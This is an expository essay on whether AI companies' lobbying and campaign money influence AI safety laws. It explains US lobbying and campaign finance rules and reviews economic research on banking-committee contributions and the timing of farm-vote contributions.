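# Do AI developers' lobbying and campaign money shape safety legislation? The evidence, tested against interest-group theory

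## What lobbying and campaign money are, and why influence is hard to show

AI safety legislation requires the developers of the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or limit severe risks, or to submit to audits. The European Union has passed such a law, several US states have debated or passed their own, and Congress has argued over whether to override the states. The companies these laws would bind, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, lobby on the bills, as do venture capital firms that invest in AI. Since 2025, AI companies and investors have also paid for large election campaigns in the United States. It is hard to show whether any of this has changed what the laws say or which bills pass. Economists and political scientists have studied the same question in older industries for decades, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

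### The legal forms of political money

Lobbying is paid communication with legislators or officials meant to influence a law or rule. Lobbyists offer legislators arguments, draft text and sometimes free staff work, but not money. Federal law doesn't limit how much a company may spend on lobbying, but it does require registration. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to make more than one contact with covered officials and who spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm must register once it earns more than $3,500 a quarter from a client for lobbying. A chief executive who phones two senators but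 spends less than 20 per cent of their working time on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist.

Registered lobbyists file quarterly reports that give the client, the sums involved, broad issue codes, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The figures are fairly reliable. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses on 94 per cent of reports, though about 22 per cent of reports may have failed to disclose properly a lobbyist's earlier government job. A larger problem is that the filings do not name the legislators a group lobbied, an omission that *Are PAC Contributions and Lobbying Linked?* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi, 2000) criticises.

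Giving money to candidates is a separate activity with tighter rules. A company may not give its own funds to a candidate for federal office, but it may run a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary gifts from individuals such as employees and passes them on. Under the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an established PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election and an individual may give $3,500. Primary and general elections count separately, so a PAC may give a candidate up to $10,000 in a normal cycle. States set their own rules for state elections, and some, including California, let companies give directly to candidates.

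A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with them, and companies may pay into it from their own funds. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* struck down the ban on corporate political spending. Goodliffe and Herrnson, in *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections*, put super PAC spending at $62.6 million in the 2010 elections and almost $4.1 billion in 2024. Campaigns can get around the coordination rule through redboxing, the practice of posting messages and footage on public web pages for outside groups to pick up and use.

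For most of this period, businesses rarely set up super PACs. They registered only 22 of the super PACs active in congressional races between 2010 and 2016. Those 22 spent $33 million, while businesses spent some $20 billion on federal lobbying. Goodliffe and Herrnson suggest that businesses held back because a super PAC cannot coordinate with officeholders, which makes it a poor way to build relationships with them, and because campaign spending can antagonise powerful politicians, shareholders and customers. The AI super PACs that appeared in 2025 depart from this pattern.

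Companies can also work through non-profit groups, typically "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may lobby freely and may buy election advertising as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it generally does not have to publish its donors' names. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings show the group's name and not the original donor's.

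Federal law makes it a crime to give an official anything of value, including a campaign contribution, in return for an official act. Courts require clear proof of such an exchange, because nearly every candidate raises money from people who want something. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), an extortion case, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show an explicit promise by the official. So a senator who offers to kill a bill for $5,000 commits a crime, but it is ordinarily legal for a senator to accept $5,000, take the lobbyist's calls and later speak against the bill.

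The Court applies a similar distinction to campaign finance limits. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, decided on 30 June 2026, it struck down the caps on what parties may spend in consultation with their candidates. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, the majority held that such restrictions can be justified only by the need to prevent "dollars for political favors", and not by the need to prevent undue influence, access or ingratiation. The limits on gifts to candidates remain, but an individual may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, and the party may now spend unlimited amounts in consultation with the candidates it chooses to help.

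Any trade between a company and a legislator therefore has to stay unspoken, and neither side could sue if the other broke it. The formal theory of these trades starts from that fact, and economists have tested the theory on banking legislation.

### Four accounts of what the activity does

In one account, set out by Ansolabehere and his co-authors, candidates want funds because they raise the chance of re-election, and in return they give donors time and work, or take positions that lose them votes in their constituency. Committee chairs and party leaders can provide the same service more easily, so donors who want service should favour them. Ansolabehere and his co-authors grouped donors by their ratio of lobbying to PAC spending, as a measure of how much each wanted access. Groups that spent at least $6 on lobbying for every PAC dollar supplied over 60 per cent of corporate PAC money,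 and they split their contributions between the parties far more evenly than groups that lobbied little.

On a second account, lobbyists supply information and labour to legislators who are short of both. Persuasion may play little part, since a lobbyist can simply help a sympathetic member do more of what the member already wanted. This account seems to fit AI well. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law review article sceptical of AI-specific statutes, notes that regulators without expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance. But there is some evidence against the simplest version of the account. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments to federal agencies on AI, and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length. The pattern may differ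 in private briefings.

Money may also work by changing who holds office. Donors can help candidates who already agree with them win, without changing any legislator's mind. Donors with this aim would be expected to concentrate on close races and care less about which committees a candidate sits on. Ideological groups in the United States tend to give this way.

The fourth account is deterrence. A group that can credibly threaten to spend heavily against its opponents may never have to do so, so its actual spending understates its influence. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support like-minded candidates and "oppose candidates who aim to kill America's advanced technological future". A policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that many elected officials took this as opposition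 to any regulation of general-purpose AI. This is one person's report of other people's impressions, but it shows how deterrence would start.

### What policy insiders said in early 2024

The same interview study is the best early account of how AI companies try to influence US policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to one serving and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four think-tank experts from the EU and the UK. They did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

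They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which covers private meetings, dinners and ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. Ten interviewees named the funding and steering of academic research, and nine named "information management", such as withholding details of how a company trained its model. Only four called donations and gifts an important channel at the time, and a fifth expected them to become one. The interviews took place before the industry's large super PACs existed, so that figure is a useful baseline.

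"Regulatory capture" is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Much public argument about it assumes that big firms want heavy rules to keep out smaller rivals. Most of these interviewees worried instead about weak rules or none, and most did not think that US AI policy had already been captured.

These numbers count interviews in which an expert thought a channel important. They do not measure its effect on legislation, since a channel can be conspicuous without changing a bill. Interviewees were chosen for their expertise and by referral, so the proportions do not generalise beyond them, and giving them a list of channels probably shaped their answers. The design also has no comparison, so it cannot show what a bill would have said if the companies had not tried to influence it. A later project, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps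 how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about AI. It has the same limitation, because reports of attempted influence do not show whether the attempts succeeded.

### Why a correlation between money and votes proves little

The obvious alternative is to compare each legislator's roll-call vote with the money they received from the industry. Recipients often vote the industry's way, but this is very little evidence that the money caused their votes.

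In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 60 oppose a safety bill before any donor appears. A company's PAC then gives $5,000 to each of those 60 and nothing to the rest. The bill fails 60 to 40, and the donations predict every vote even though they changed none.

The general form is a standard result in statistics. Suppose that

vote against the bill = *a* + *b* × money + *c* × prior opposition + chance,

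where *b* is the effect we want to know. Prior opposition is hard to observe. A researcher who leaves it out and compares votes with money alone will on average estimate *b* + *c* × *d*, where *d* measures how much more opposed the better-funded members already were. If donors reward their friends, *d* is positive, and the estimate will be positive even when *b* is zero. The error can also run the other way. A company that spends its money on waverers and leaves its safe friends alone makes *d* negative, which can hide a real effect.

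Better data on legislators' opinions would reduce this problem, but recorded votes also come late in the process. A sponsor might, for example, remove an outside audit requirement from a bill after learning that the industry will fight it, then win a comfortable majority, with industry money on both sides of the vote. The roll call would show no influence, even though the lobbying had largely succeeded. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the stage before any draft exists might matter most, because that is when the framing is set. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for industry influence at that stage through a close reading of six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. Such work can identify whose view of the technology dominated the hearings, but it is harder to show that the law would otherwise have been different.

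Influence can also keep a bill from being introduced. If a legislator drops an idea because a donor would object, or because a colleague lost a seat over something similar, there is no vote, no amendment and usually no document. Because deterrence would leave so little record, it is the easiest of the four accounts to assert and the hardest to test.

Comparing the finished text with a company's wishes does not solve these problems either. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who points out that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. Officials may have reached the same view on their own, or another group may have asked for the same thing. Tran and colleagues also review research on federal rulemaking. Several studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but computational studies of large sets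 of comments find at best weak associations between requests and outcomes. One researcher, Love, examined 854 federal rules and found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

### What better evidence looks like

The simplest kind of stronger evidence is a dated request followed by a matching amendment. A company asks for a particular change in a letter, and the change appears in the next version of the bill but not in the previous one. The case that the company caused the change is stronger when the wording is unusual, when nobody else asked for it, or when the sponsor says publicly why the text changed. It is weaker when universities, small firms and the governor's office all wanted the same edit, as often happens with a prominent bill. This method also detects the influence of lobbying more easily than that of campaign money,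 because requests leave a paper trail and a legislator's gratitude or fear seldom does.

Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. In one published by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members of the group who had given to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen set of offices that these members were donors. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. Prior agreement cannot explain the difference, because the two groups of offices differed only by chance. The experiment shows that donors get more access, but not that this access changes legislation. Researchers are unlikely to randomise real contributions on a scale that would settle that question.

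Some events change a legislator's usefulness to donors without changing the legislator's views. For example, a member may join or leave the committee that controls an industry's bills, or become likely to retire. If donors only wanted to support people who agreed with them, a change of committee should make little difference to their giving. If they were paying for help that only a committee member can provide, they should give more to members who join the committee and less to those who leave. This tests what donors think they are buying, but showing that they receive it takes further evidence. Research on the House Banking Committee relies on such changes.

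## Banks, securities firms and the House Banking Committee: exchange without contracts

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred American commercial banks from underwriting securities, which means buying newly issued shares and bonds from companies to sell to investors. Other laws kept banks out of most insurance. By the 1980s the banks wanted Congress to lift these restrictions, while securities firms and insurance companies wanted to keep them. All three industries ran PACs and spent much of their political effort fighting one another. In 1995 a broad reform bill failed even though the President, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairmen of both congressional banking committees favoured wider powers for banks. Congress did not remove the barriers until 1999.

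The fight is useful for research because there were businesses on every side. A legislator who simply liked business had no obvious reason to prefer one of the three industries, so general sympathy for business could not easily explain who funded whom. The economists Kroszner and Stratmann (1998) used the fight to test a theory of how donors and legislators trade favours that no court will enforce, in *Interest-Group Competition and the Organization of Congress*.

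### From unenforceable promises to standing committees

An interest group might want to pay a legislator for a specific task, such as getting an amendment into a bill, but no contract can enforce the deal. If the group pays first, the legislator gains nothing more by doing the work, and if the legislator works first, the group has no reason to pay. Two parties who expect to deal only once will foresee this and will not trade, even when both would gain.

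Repeated dealing can take the place of a contract between an interest group and a legislator. The group can stop giving if the legislator takes its money and does nothing, and the legislator can spend the time on constituency work instead if the group stops paying. Both keep their word if the future relationship is worth more to each of them than cheating once. Economists call this a reputational equilibrium.

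It depends on the same people meeting often, on the same subject, over a long period. If legislators moved to a new subject every session, an insurance company would have to start over each time with people it had no reason to trust. The House Banking Committee, as a standing committee, avoided this problem because it had permanent authority over banking bills and members who won re-election could in effect keep their seats on it. Banks, securities firms and insurers therefore dealt with many of the same members for years. Besides votes, they could see who introduced bills and amendments, who negotiated with colleagues, who pressed regulators at hearings, and who argued their case in the press.

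Kroszner and Stratmann also claim that this helps to explain why the committees exist. Legislators want contributions, and specialised committees with secure seats bring in more of them. In *Congressional Committees as Reputation-building Mechanisms* (2000), they call the arrangement "second-best" because enforceable contracts would bring in still more if the law allowed them. They use this argument to reinterpret the revolt against Speaker Joseph Cannon early in the twentieth century, which gave rise to the modern committee system, and the reforms that followed Watergate.

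The historical claim is harder to accept than the account of giving. Committees also let members build expertise and help parties manage their agenda, and other political scientists explain committees by those functions. Members of Congress also specialise less than the theory predicts. *Access scarcity, legislative generalization, and the business-oriented shift of the congressional agenda* (2024) cites Volden and Wiseman's finding that most legislators spread themselves over too many subjects. But committees could support repeated dealing even if Congress created them for other reasons.

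The best-known economic model of lobbying leaves out the problem of trust altogether. In *Protection for Sale* (1994), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman set out to explain tariffs. Each organised industry presents the government with a schedule that attaches a sum of money to every possible trade policy. The government then chooses the policy that gives the highest value of

contributions + *a* × social welfare,

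where *a* is the weight it puts on the public's welfare relative to money. Organised industries obtain protection at the expense of everyone else, and they obtain less of it when *a* is large. Once the government has acted, the industries pay what their schedules promised, because the model assumes that they do.

The two theories are compatible. Grossman and Helpman describe the terms of a bargain, and Kroszner and Stratmann explain why anybody would stick to it. But in *Protection for Sale*, a politician about to retire can make the same deal as one with twenty years ahead, while in Kroszner and Stratmann's account the retiring politician is a much worse partner. Their theory can therefore be tested with data on politicians' careers.

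### When the trade holds: a simplified example

The simplified argument below illustrates the condition for a reputational equilibrium. It is not Kroszner and Stratmann's own model.

In each round, such as a two-year election cycle, a group pays a legislator *w*. The legislator then decides whether to do work that takes time and effort valued at *c* and is worth *b* to the group. The continuation factor *d* is the weight the legislator puts on the next round, equal to patience multiplied by the chance that the relationship continues. If the legislator ever takes the money and does nothing, the group stops giving for good.

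A legislator who keeps faith gains *w* − *c* in every round. The next round counts for *d*, the one after it for *d*², and so on, so the total is

(*w* − *c*) × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*w* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

A legislator who cheats gains *w* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping faith is at least as good if

(*w* − *c*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c* / *d*.

The group will not pay more than the work is worth, so *w* cannot exceed *b*. Both conditions can hold together only if *c* / *d* is no greater than *b*, or

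*d* ≥ *c* / *b*.

If *c* = 40 and *b* = 80, the trade needs a continuation factor, *d*, of at least 0.5. If the legislator's patience is 0.9 and the relationship has a 95 per cent chance of surviving to the next round, *d* is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The group must then pay at least 40 / 0.855, or about 46.8, which leaves the legislator with a gain of about 6.8 a round. Cheating would save the legislator 40 of effort once but forfeit future gains worth the same amount, so this payment is just enough to make the legislator willing to do the work.

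If the legislator is equally patient but has only an even chance of still being there for the next trade, the continuation factor falls to 0.45, and the payment needed to keep the legislator to the bargain rises to 88.9. That is more than the work is worth, so the trade doesn't happen. An enforceable contract would let both sides gain, because the work still costs 40 and is worth 80.

The threshold is the same whoever moves first. If the legislator works first, the group is tempted to cheat, and it keeps its promise only if *w* is no more than *d* × *b*. The legislator needs *w* to be at least *c*, so the trade again requires *d* to be at least *c* / *b*.

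A legislator who can easily replace one donor with another is harder to hold to a promise. If a legislator who cheated could move to a new donor and net *v* in every later round, the payment needed would rise from *c* / *d* to *c* / *d* + *v*. With the first set of numbers and *v* = 40, the payment needed would be 86.8, and the trade would fail even for a legislator with a secure seat. Kroszner and Stratmann's fuller account addresses this problem with a model by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray, in which partners can leave and start again elsewhere. Some people in that model care too little about the future to be trusted, and a stranger cannot tell who they are. New relationships therefore begin with small stakes, which grow as each side proves reliable. A legislator who cheats an old donor has to start again with small stakes with a new one, which makes cheating costly.

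The example also bears on the old puzzle of why policy, if it is for sale, seems so cheap. Leone Sciabolazza, Lin and Patacchini put total campaign spending in a recent US election cycle at roughly $22 billion, a small fraction of what the federal government spends. In the example, the lowest payment that works is *c* / *d*, which depends on the legislator's costs and not on the value of the favour. If the work were worth 8,000 instead of 80, a group with no rivals could still get it for 46.8. Small contributions are therefore compatible with both valuable favours and almost worthless ones, so we can infer little from their size. Rival bidders could push the price up, as long as the legislator was willing to sell to either side.

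### Reputation or ambiguity

A legislator might raise more money by staying vague about whether to side with the banks or the securities firms. Such a legislator could collect from both year after year, or sell support to the higher bidder each time an issue came up. Economists had built several models in which candidates gain votes by being ambiguous, and the same reasoning extends to donors.

Kroszner and Stratmann's theory implies that groups will give most to members of the committee that controls their issue. This prediction does not distinguish between the two strategies, because a fence-sitter on the committee also has more to offer donors. But the two strategies imply different patterns over a legislator's career.

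| What to observe | If a clear reputation pays | If ambiguity pays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donors who give again, as a member's time on a committee grows | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Share of donors who give again, as the member becomes likely to leave | Falls | Does not change |
| Donors to long-serving members, where industries compete | Come mainly from one side | Come from all sides |
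| Total contributions to members with many repeat donors | Higher | Lower |

The first two rows make up the repeat-giving prediction. Donors learn which members are reliable, keep funding those who help them and drop the rest. They have less reason to invest in a member who will soon leave. The third row is the side-taking prediction. If donors trade money for particular votes, that should also affect when they give, and economists have tested this timing prediction on farm policy.

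### How the rival financial industries gave

In the fight over bank powers, contributions fit the pattern in the reputation column. The financial industries were the largest source of PAC money, at roughly 20 per cent of the total, and Kroszner and Stratmann found that the competing groups gave disproportionately to members of the banking committees. On the House Banking Committee, members who received more from commercial banks tended to receive less from insurers and securities firms. The longer members stayed on the committee, the more their financial-sector money came from one of the three industries.

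The most informative result is that members' funding narrowed the longer they served. If they had been auctioning their support, long service would have given them more chances to collect from every side. The narrowing therefore counts against fence-sitting as the usual strategy.

The side-taking result shows that donors learn about legislators, but it is weaker evidence that anyone was trading. Suppose that every member arrived with fixed views on bank powers, perhaps because of a large insurer in the district, and never did anything in return for a contribution. Donors would still be unsure at first which members were on their side. They would find out by watching the committee at work, then give only to those members to keep them in office. Funding would narrow in the same way. Kroszner and Stratmann allow for this in their later work, where they write that a favoured group may give to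 induce further effort or simply to keep a reliable legislator in Congress.

### Repeat giving across the whole House

In *Corporate Campaign Contributions, Repeat Giving, and the Rewards to Legislator Reputation* (2005), Kroszner and Stratmann widened the test from one committee to the whole House of Representatives. The study, which they had circulated in 1999, used contributions from 1,209 corporate PACs over the seven election cycles from 1983/84 to 1995/96. Each of the 2,074 observations covers one incumbent seeking re-election in one cycle.

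They measured a legislator's reputation by the percentage of donors who came back. To calculate it, they divided the number of PACs that gave in both the previous and current cycles by the average number that gave per cycle. If 100 PACs gave to a member last time, 120 gave this time and 66 gave both times, the figure is 66 / 110, or 60 per cent. The average in their data was 61 per cent.

The raw correlation between this figure and time on committees was positive but small, at 0.11. Some members may attract loyal donors throughout their careers, so Kroszner and Stratmann compared each member with the same member at other times, controlling for committee memberships, chairmanships, ideology, the last election result and national changes from cycle to cycle. Doubling a member's average time on committees was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in repeat giving. Time in the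 House had a similar effect when they considered it alone. When they included both measures together, the committee estimate barely fell and remained statistically significant, while the estimate for time in the House fell by about half and was no longer significant.

If donors were rewarding general experience or power, time in the House should have mattered at least as much as time on the committee. The result therefore supports the theory's claim that donors and legislators build their relationships through committees. But the two kinds of seniority are highly correlated (0.79), so their effects are hard to separate. The estimate for House service is also imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as that of committee service. The measure includes every corporate PAC that gave to a member, whether or not it had business before the member's committee, which makes it a rather indirect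 test of relationships between committees and the industries they oversee.

Kroszner and Stratmann tested the effect of a shorter horizon by estimating each member's chance of being in a final term, using age to separate the prospect of leaving from other influences. About 17 per cent of observations of members in their forties were from a final term, against 31 per cent for members in their seventies. A rise in the predicted chance of leaving from 10 to 40 per cent went with a fall of nearly five points in repeat giving. This fits the example above, in which a lower continuation factor prevents a trade that would otherwise benefit both sides. The estimate depends on age affecting repeat giving only through the chance of leaving, which may not be quite right if, for instance, older members put less effort into fundraising. They also had to compare different members with one another, because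 the method did not work when they tried to follow each member over time.

Repeat giving was slightly lower for members who had won by large margins, although a safe seat should make for a longer relationship with donors. Kroszner and Stratmann had anticipated that a safe seat might either raise or lower repeat giving, because a secure member is a better long-term partner but needs campaign money less and may therefore do less to earn it.

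Finally, they asked whether members with clear reputations receive more corporate PAC money. The correlation between the percentage of repeat donors and total corporate PAC contributions was 0.28. Controlling for the characteristics of members and districts reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the method. In further estimates, a typical difference between members in repeat giving (one standard deviation) was associated with roughly $4,000 to $20,000 more in corporate PAC money in 1985 dollars, or 6 to 30 per cent of the average.

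Ambiguity does not seem to have been the better strategy for raising money, since that would have produced a negative relationship. It is less certain that reputation caused the higher totals, because a popular or skilful member might attract both loyal donors and large sums. Kroszner and Stratmann tried to deal with this by replacing each member's repeat-giving figure with a prediction based on either repeat giving in the previous cycle or the member's rank on repeat giving itself, but popularity could affect either of these too. When they followed the same members over time, total corporate contributions fell somewhat as committee service lengthened, though the estimate was on the edge of statistical significance. This result fits the theory poorly, since contributions should rise if trust builds up gradually.

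Bronars and Lott (1997) examined how politicians themselves behave in their last terms. If voters or donors choose politicians who already share their preferences, those politicians should behave the same way once they no longer face re-election, but if the need for votes or money was shaping their behaviour, it should change. Kroszner and Stratmann's data cannot settle this question, because they cover what donors do as a legislator's career nears its end, not what the legislator does.

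### What happens when members gain or lose a seat

Later researchers used changes of committee to separate paying for help from supporting friends.

*Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2016) studies members of Congress who lost committee seats against their will. As Powell (2014) explains in a summary of an earlier version, a party that loses many seats in an election is also entitled to fewer places on committees, and its losses fall unevenly across them. For example, a party's allotment on each of two committees might drop from 30 places to 22. If ten of its members on one committee lost their elections, the other 20 can all stay. If only two lost on the other, six of the survivors have to leave, mainly because of how their colleagues fared and not because they changed their minds about the industry.

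Industries that the committee oversaw cut their contributions to these exiled members and gave instead to new committee members from the opposite party. Partisan groups gave more to the exiles, as one would expect of donors who want their own side to win elections.

Donors who only wanted to back like-minded members would hardly have switched to newcomers from the other party. Powell and Grimmer's result therefore supports the committee prediction much more strongly than a simple comparison of members on and off the committee would. It also fills part of the gap left by the banking study, because it shows that access-seeking donors care about a member's position as well as who the member is.

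This fits the rest of the theory less well. Powell and Grimmer conclude that business donors seek short-term access, and Kalla and Broockman, whose experiment found that donors got more meetings with senior staff, call the pattern "suggestive of a spot market for influence". In a spot market, buyers pay for immediate delivery and owe the seller no loyalty, whereas Kroszner and Stratmann describe relationships that take years to develop. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a member who has left the committee can do less for the industry, so *b* falls in the example above and the trade may no longer be worthwhile. Donors must also start somewhere with new members, and in Ghosh and Ray's model they start small. Still, we might expect a donor who had spent ten years learning that a member was reliable to keep up the relationship for a while, in case the member returned to the committee.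 The speed of the switch suggests that many businesses value the committee seat more than the member's record.

Evidence from the states covers many more legislators. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, matched committee assignments in all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 to contributions from ten industries. Their data contain more than 300,000 pairings of a candidate with a type of committee. They compared the change in an industry's giving to legislators who joined the relevant committee with the change over the same period in its giving to those who did not.

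In a simple comparison, committee members received nearly four times as much from the relevant industry as other legislators. Most of that gap was not caused by the seat, since future members were already receiving more from the industry years before they joined. Joining the committee raised contributions by roughly 25 per cent. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Some legislators whom an industry already supports end up on the committees that matter to it, and the industry gives them more once they join.

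The increase was largest in insurance, where contributions more than doubled. Contributions from banking rose by around 60 per cent, close to the rise in agriculture, while defence and education showed no clear increase. State law matters a great deal to insurers and banks but hardly at all to defence contractors, which suggests that donors were thinking about policy. Donors from unrelated industries generally gave little or no more when a legislator joined a committee, so the new member's greater prominence does not explain the increases.

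Industries also gave to legislators with power over the committees. Legislators who gained control of committee assignments saw a larger proportional rise in contributions than those who joined a relevant committee. This estimate excludes the other advantages of being a leader. As a stricter check, Fouirnaies and Hall looked at leaders who kept the same post while the rules gave them the assignment power or took it away. The 17 such cases showed the same pattern but were too few to be statistically convincing. Members who joined a rules committee, which decides how the chamber will consider bills, also received more.

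Kroszner and Stratmann claim that exchange needs a long time horizon, so they expected term limits to make a reputational equilibrium much harder to sustain. State term limits provide a rough test. After states introduced them, interest groups stopped giving extra to the leaders who assign committee places, as the claim would suggest, but kept giving extra to members of the relevant committees. Direct access seems to need less time than the theory supposes, or else several years in office are enough to build a worthwhile relationship.

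### Whether policy moved

These studies all measure what donors did, and together they make it hard to believe that business PACs give only to help like-minded candidates. Powell infers that donors "at least anticipate that the donations will influence policy". But the donors could be wrong, and the sums are small enough that a company could keep making this mistake for years without much harm.

There is little direct evidence that they are right. Fouirnaies and Hall acknowledge that researchers rarely find any positive effect of contributions on policy. Contributions may not matter much, but Fouirnaies and Hall favor the explanation that the benefits of access are too subtle for the usual methods to detect. Powell, in *Money and Internal Influence in Congress*, argues that recorded votes are unlikely to show an effect because they are so visible and an explicit trade would be illegal. In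 her account, money has its effect before the vote. Members who raise funds for their colleagues are more likely to become committee and party leaders, and they find it easier to win votes for their own bills.

Even if an industry clearly influenced legislation, its contributions might not be the cause. *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective* (Milyo, Primo and Groseclose 2000) points out that corporate PACs supply only about 10 per cent of the money spent on congressional campaigns, and that major corporations spend far more on lobbying or philanthropy than their PACs give away. Groups that give also tend to lobby. Fouirnaies and Hall cite a study of Missouri's 2013 session in which every group that made PAC contributions and supported one of the bills under study also employed a lobbyist. A new committee member courted by an industry probably gets briefings, draft amendments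 and meetings as well as cheques. Data on contributions show which members an industry is courting, but they cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the lobbying.

The banking case shows how hard it is to prove that contributions affected legislation. For about fifteen years, well-funded industries with reliable allies on the committees blocked one another's bills. Kroszner and Stratmann note that members who build a clear reputation with one side may become unwilling to compromise, so that nothing passes. The stalemate suited the securities firms and insurers, because existing law already protected them. But the contribution data do not show that the bills would have passed without the money, and changes in technology, law and the economics of finance had upset the balance between the industries before Congress acted in 1999.

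## Farm and sugar votes: the timing of contributions and their effect

Research on the banking committees shows whom donors fund. Farm policy is better for studying when they give and whether their money changes votes. Congress rewrites the main farm law every few years, and House members vote separately on support for sugar, dairy, peanuts, tobacco and wheat. Each programme is worth a lot to a small group of producers and costs everyone else very little, so it is clear which donors care about each vote, and few voters follow it.

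### Why the order of payment matters

Without a contract between a group and a legislator, whoever moves second can cheat. In the banking section's example, both sides had the same continuation factor, so the order of moves did not affect whether they could trade. The order matters when one side has a longer future than the other. The extension below is again only an illustration.

In the earlier example, the work cost the legislator *c* = 40 and was worth *b* = 80 to the group. If the group pays first, the payment *w* must be at least 46.8 for an established legislator (factor 0.855) and 88.9 for one who is likely to leave (factor 0.45). Because 88.9 is more than the work is worth to the group, it does not pay the second legislator in advance.

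Now suppose the legislator works first. The group already has what it wanted and must decide whether to pay. Let *d* stand for the group's own continuation factor. If the group pays now and in every later round, it loses *w* today and gains *b* − *w* each time after that, which is worth

−*w* + *d* × (*b* − *w*) / (1 − *d*).

If it refuses, it keeps its money and gets no more help, which is worth zero by comparison. Paying is at least as good if

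*w* ≤ *d* × *b*.

An established group with a factor of 0.855 can therefore credibly promise up to 68.4. The legislator will accept 40 or more, so the two can trade even if the legislator is about to leave. A newcomer with a factor of 0.45 can credibly promise only 36, which is less than the legislator will accept.

| | Established group (0.855) | New group (0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Established legislator (0.855) | Pays 46.8 to 80 before the vote, or 40 to 68.4 after it | Pays 46.8 to 80 before the vote |
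| Legislator likely to leave (0.45) | Pays 40 to 68.4 after the vote | No trade |

These figures assume that other legislators and donors learn about broken promises. A retiring legislator cannot punish a group next year, so the group has a reason to pay only if other legislators would hear that it broke its promise and stop working for it. Likewise, an established legislator who cheats a newcomer must expect to lose the trust of other donors. If nobody else finds out, the relationship lasts only as long as the less durable party, and every trade in the table that involves a factor of 0.45 fails. Although contributions are public, the understandings behind them are not, so it is hard to know how often others learn of a broken promise.

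The example also shows why payment should come close to the vote. If a group waits until the next election cycle to pay, a legislator who is likely to leave will value the payment at only 0.45 × *w*, and will again want 88.9 for work that costs 40. Paying a whole cycle in advance is risky for the group, because the legislator may leave before the vote. The timing prediction is therefore that if donors trade money for votes, contributions should rise in the weeks around the votes that matter to them, as well as before elections. Donors who only want to help like-minded candidates win have much less reason to follow the legislative calendar.

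A young industry should find it hard to get legislators' help in return for contributions it will make later. However rich its companies are, legislators have no record from which to judge whether it will pay afterwards or still be active in politics in two years. The example implies that it will mostly contribute in advance, and to long-serving members. AI companies and investors are in roughly this position, because they began large-scale election spending only in 2025. They might get round the problem by giving through an older trade association or by hiring lobbyists whom legislators already trust.

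### Contributions around farm votes

In *The Market for Congressional Votes*, Stratmann (1998) compared the dates of PAC contributions with the dates of events in Congress that mattered to the donors. Contributions rose in the weeks around those events and around elections. He concluded that PACs were trying to influence both congressional votes and elections, and that they used timing as an easy way to stop legislators from going back on a deal.

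*Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting* (Stratmann 1995), an earlier study by the same economist, examined whether the timing of a contribution changes its effect. It covered ten votes from 1981 and 1985 on price supports and quotas for farm products. Contributions made around the time of the vote had a larger effect than those made one or two years earlier. Farm interests won seven of the ten votes, and Stratmann estimated that they would have lost five of those seven without contributions.

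The timing of contributions therefore fit the prediction in this first test, but donors who never bought a vote might give at the same times. A farm bill makes sugar growers pay attention to Congress. They see which members speak up for them and may send money to thank those members or help keep them in office. Members may also hold fundraisers then because they know the growers are paying attention. Similarly, Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020) found in 28 years of data that oil and gas companies gave more to members of Congress the more those members had voted against environmental policies. They take this as evidence that companies invest in legislators with a proven record, but payment after the vote could produce the same pattern.

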